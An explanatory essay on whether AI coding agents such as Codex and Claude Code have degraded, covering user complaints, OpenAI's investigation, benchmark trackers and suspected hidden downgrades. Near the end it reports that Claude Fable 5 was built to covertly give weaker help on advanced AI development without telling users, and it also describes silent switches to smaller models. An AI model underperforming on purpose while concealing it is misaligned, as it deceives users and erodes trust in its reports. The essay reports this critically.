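Users would complain of degradation even if nothing had changed. Suppose a million programmers each give an agent 20 tasks a week, and each task has an 80% chance of success. By chance alone, about 2,600 of them will see at least ten tasks fail in a given week. Many will have had good weeks before and will reasonably suspect an update. Some will post about it and find each other, while the hundreds of thousands who had an ordinary week have no reason to post.

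People's expectations also rise, and they give the agent harder work once it has managed the easy work. OpenAI found some evidence of this in Codex. Sessions had stayed about the same length, but users were connecting more outside tools, and OpenAI's tests favored simple setups. A programmer who adds six tools can therefore be right that results have got worse, even though the company changed nothing.

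A complaint is much more useful to an engineer if it includes the date, the version, the settings and an example that fails repeatedly. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading*, a developer calls Codex "progressively awful" and says it takes five minutes to answer questions that rival tools answer in 30 seconds. But the post begins "Maybe it's me", and readers can't tell from it whether that is true. A cluster of similar reports that starts on one day is also good evidence, even if each report is vague.

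Detailed reports can still be hard to interpret. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, audited her own sessions and found that Claude Code was editing files before it had read enough of them. She concluded that the model was thinking less. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she was probably misreading some of the data, because Anthropic had only stopped displaying the full reasoning. Nine days after that article, Anthropic published its account of the bug that had been deleting Claude's earlier reasoning. Laurenzo was therefore right that something was wrong, although Cherny may also have been right about the display.

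### OpenAI's investigation of Codex

Complaints about Codex increased around the launch of its new model, GPT-5-Codex, on September 15, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), the company saw no sign of a problem in its own use or its main product statistics, but it assigned some of its best engineers to investigate. One group spent a working week just thinking up possible causes and testing them one by one.

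The team trained statistical models to find which factors were associated with users staying or leaving, hour by hour. The factors were the AI model, the version of Codex, the operating system, the time of day, the type of hardware, the server cluster and the user's plan. Whether users stay is a crude measure of quality, since a programmer may leave because the work is finished. But the analysis gave some support to a separate test of each type of hardware, which had found slightly worse performance on some older machines. OpenAI removed those machines.

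A second problem was compaction. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarize it and continues from the summary. More sessions were using compaction than before, and OpenAI's tests confirmed that results got worse each time it happened in a session. The company stopped Codex from making summaries of summaries and added a warning that long conversations can make the model less accurate.

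One complaint was that Codex sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. In one example, an answer about a program's code began in English and ended in Korean. The cause was a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format. OpenAI estimated that the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Even if every one of those sessions had failed, an 80% success rate would have dropped only to 79.8%, and detecting that drop would take about 630,000 tasks per version. Users noticed the bug because the change of language was obvious.

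Much of what the team checked was harmless. Engineers reviewed more than 100 code changes to the system that passes requests to the model. They found that the system had begun adding two blank-line characters to the input, but this did not affect performance. Two months of changes to the prompt had done no harm either. Users had complained of slowness, but average delays had become shorter. In some reported cases, the model had been retrying a stuck task and waiting longer each time.

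OpenAI concluded that the complaints came from a mixture of small faults and changes in how people used Codex, rather than from a single large fault. This is plausible, and the company published enough detail to make it more than a bare denial, but the investigation missed at least one fault.

A developer found the fault in January 2026. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traces it to a security measure in the version of Codex that OpenAI released on October 1, 2025. Because of this measure, programs started by Codex could run with different environment variables (settings inherited from the user's system) than programs started by the user. On certain machines, the programs that Codex started then fell back to another way of working. According to Fitch, there was no obvious error message, and the fault appeared only in OpenAI's public releases.

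OpenAI had tested every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onward and found no loss of performance, even though version 0.43 was faulty. Presumably the test machines were not set up in the way that triggered the fault. Fitch reported the cause on January 8, with a way to reproduce it, and a fix followed the next day, 100 days after the release of 0.43.

### Outside trackers

Several people outside the companies rerun a benchmark every day and publish the results. MarginLab's tracker gives Claude Code 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of real software repairs. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* explains that the tracker runs Claude Code directly, without a custom harness, so it should pick up changes to the default settings and system prompt that a test through the API would miss. The tracker also records running time and the number of tool calls. If the success rate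 falls while tool calls jump, the agent may be taking more steps without making progress.

MarginLab publishes how large a change has to be before it counts as statistically significant:

| Period | Tasks | Significant change | Drop it would catch 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | 13.8 points | About 20 points |
| Week | 350 | 4.8 points | About 7 points |
| Month | 1,400 | 2.3 points | About 3 points |

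The last column follows from the same formula as before, since a real drop equal to the threshold will cross it about half the time. If MarginLab repeats the same 50 tasks every day, these thresholds are somewhat too high. Even so, one day's result is weak evidence, and a daily test at the 5% level would produce about 18 false alarms a year if nothing changed. Anthropic's word limit of April 2026 lasted four days and lowered the score by about 3% on the one evaluation that detected it. In four days, MarginLab's tracker would have run 200 tasks, for which the threshold is about 7 points.

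Brown runs a similar tracker for Claude Code and Codex, described in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*. It plots each day's result like a stock price, with a line for the 90% confidence interval. Over 95 days, nine or ten of those intervals should miss the true rate by chance, and the stock-chart format makes it easy to mistake noise for a decline. Brown also sells access to AI models in competition with the companies that make these tools, which is a reason for some caution.

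Cost limits all of these projects. According to Chauvin and colleagues, a volunteer project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day but ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. They estimate that asking one model 100 algebra questions every hour would cost $332 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with 14 cents for their own method, which tracks the probabilities of a single token. In their later study, which used nearly tied tokens, they put the cost of monitoring an average endpoint hourly at 52 cents a year.

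These cheap methods can detect that something has changed, but not whether the answers got worse. They also test only the start of a reply, so they might miss a company making its model write less during busy hours, which is one thing users suspect. With many reasoning models, the start of the output isn't visible. Companies can also block these methods unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 tokens sent to GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, which made single-token monitoring impossible by that route.

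### Do companies secretly weaken their models?

Many users believe that companies secretly serve a cheaper version of a model, such as a quantized one, when they are short of chips. The suspicion is plausible, because Anthropic was clearly short of capacity in spring 2026 and the savings would be large. Nolan reports that OpenAI's revenue chief told staff in a memo that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough computing power, though OpenAI is a competitor and not a neutral source.

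Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it never reduces model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load", and in April 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. According to Fortune (2026), when users accused the company of hiding the Claude Code problems, it answered that the problems had specific technical causes, which it had documented in full. Fortune quotes a user who welcomed the explanation but did not trust that Anthropic had fixed everything.

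The denial is true only if "model" means the weights, because a lower effort setting can make answers worse without changing the weights. Anthropic's guide *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) distinguishes a model's fixed weights from its effort, which controls how many files Claude reads and how many steps it takes before it reports back.

When Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code in March 2026, it cited long delays, and Cherny added that users had complained about Claude consuming too many tokens. Critics thought the company was trying to save chips. The change is consistent with either motive or both, because a request that uses fewer tokens is faster for the user, takes less of the user's allowance and costs Anthropic less. Claude Code users could raise the setting again, but Nolan reports that people on the Pro plan could not do so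 in the Claude desktop app or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. The lower default therefore gave them a weaker product.

The lowered default effort setting can't explain every complaint from that spring. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that Claude Code was sloppy and repeated its mistakes even at maximum effort. The timing of his complaint fits the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, which is another reason to doubt that a single deliberate policy caused the complaints.

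Companies sometimes switch people to a smaller model, and OpenAI says in its help pages that it does this. *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (Vaughan, 2026), a personal blog post from June 2026, reports that Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours, after which ChatGPT answered with a "mini" version. Vaughan says that the app gave no notice and still displayed the name GPT-5.5. The limits may have changed since. If he is right about the label, the app did not show subscribers that they had been switched, and most of them don't read the help pages that disclosed the policy.

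The clearest case of deliberate, hidden weakening is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. One paragraph of its 319-page system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests, disclosed that the model would give less effective help with advanced AI development without telling the user. Anthropic's aim was to avoid speeding up the developers most likely to break its rules, not to save chips, and it estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected within hours, and that Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible and apologized, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

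That episode weakens the April denial, because Anthropic intentionally made some answers worse a few weeks after saying it never degraded its models. It is not evidence that the company secretly downgraded models to save money, and it had published the policy, though not where most people would look. No tracker would have detected the change, because a benchmark of ordinary software repairs contains few requests about training large AI models, and 0.03% of traffic is far too little to move an average.

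| Practice | What is publicly known | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly serving a smaller or quantized model at busy times | Suspicion and motive, but no confirmed case at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google | Compare busy and quiet hours on the same tasks |
| Switching to a smaller model after an allowance runs out | OpenAI documents it | Compare answers before and after the limit |
| Lowering the default effort | Anthropic did so for five weeks in 2026 | Run the same tasks at the default and at a fixed setting |
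| Weakening answers on certain subjects | Anthropic did so in June 2026, then made it visible | Only with tasks on the subject, or from the company's own disclosure |

The suspicion that a service gets worse at busy hours is easier to test than online arguments suggest. A drop that one programmer notices within a few days must be large, say from 80% of tasks done correctly to 60%, and running about 80 tasks at busy hours and 80 at quiet ones would reveal it four times out of five. A careful tester would use an ordinary subscription, a fixed version of the app and a fixed effort setting, and would spread the tests over several accounts in case the fault affects only some servers. A company could recognize the tests and give them better service, but that is much harder when they look like ordinary use. Outsiders would probably never find a drop of only a point or two, and individual users wouldn't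 notice it, but across a hundred million subscribers it would still produce a great many wrong answers.

Even clear evidence of degradation would not prove the company's motive or that it had swapped the model. *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, a user's analysis in Japanese, examined periods from mid-June 2026 when Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to get worse and then recover. It found too little evidence to say that Anthropic had substituted other weights, and listed many other things that could change under the same model name, including the system prompt, effort setting, compaction and app version.

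Identity tests have the same limit. *AgentProv* (2026) checks which tools a model chooses in set situations and compares those choices with the ones made by a trusted copy of the model. This can give strong evidence that a host is selling a different model from the one it claims, but it can't prove which model is running. Outsiders also have no trusted copy of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

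The companies could settle much of this by attaching a record of the model snapshot, effort setting and server type to each answer. OpenAI's feedback tool can already trace a reported Codex conversation to the hardware that ran it, but users don't see that information.
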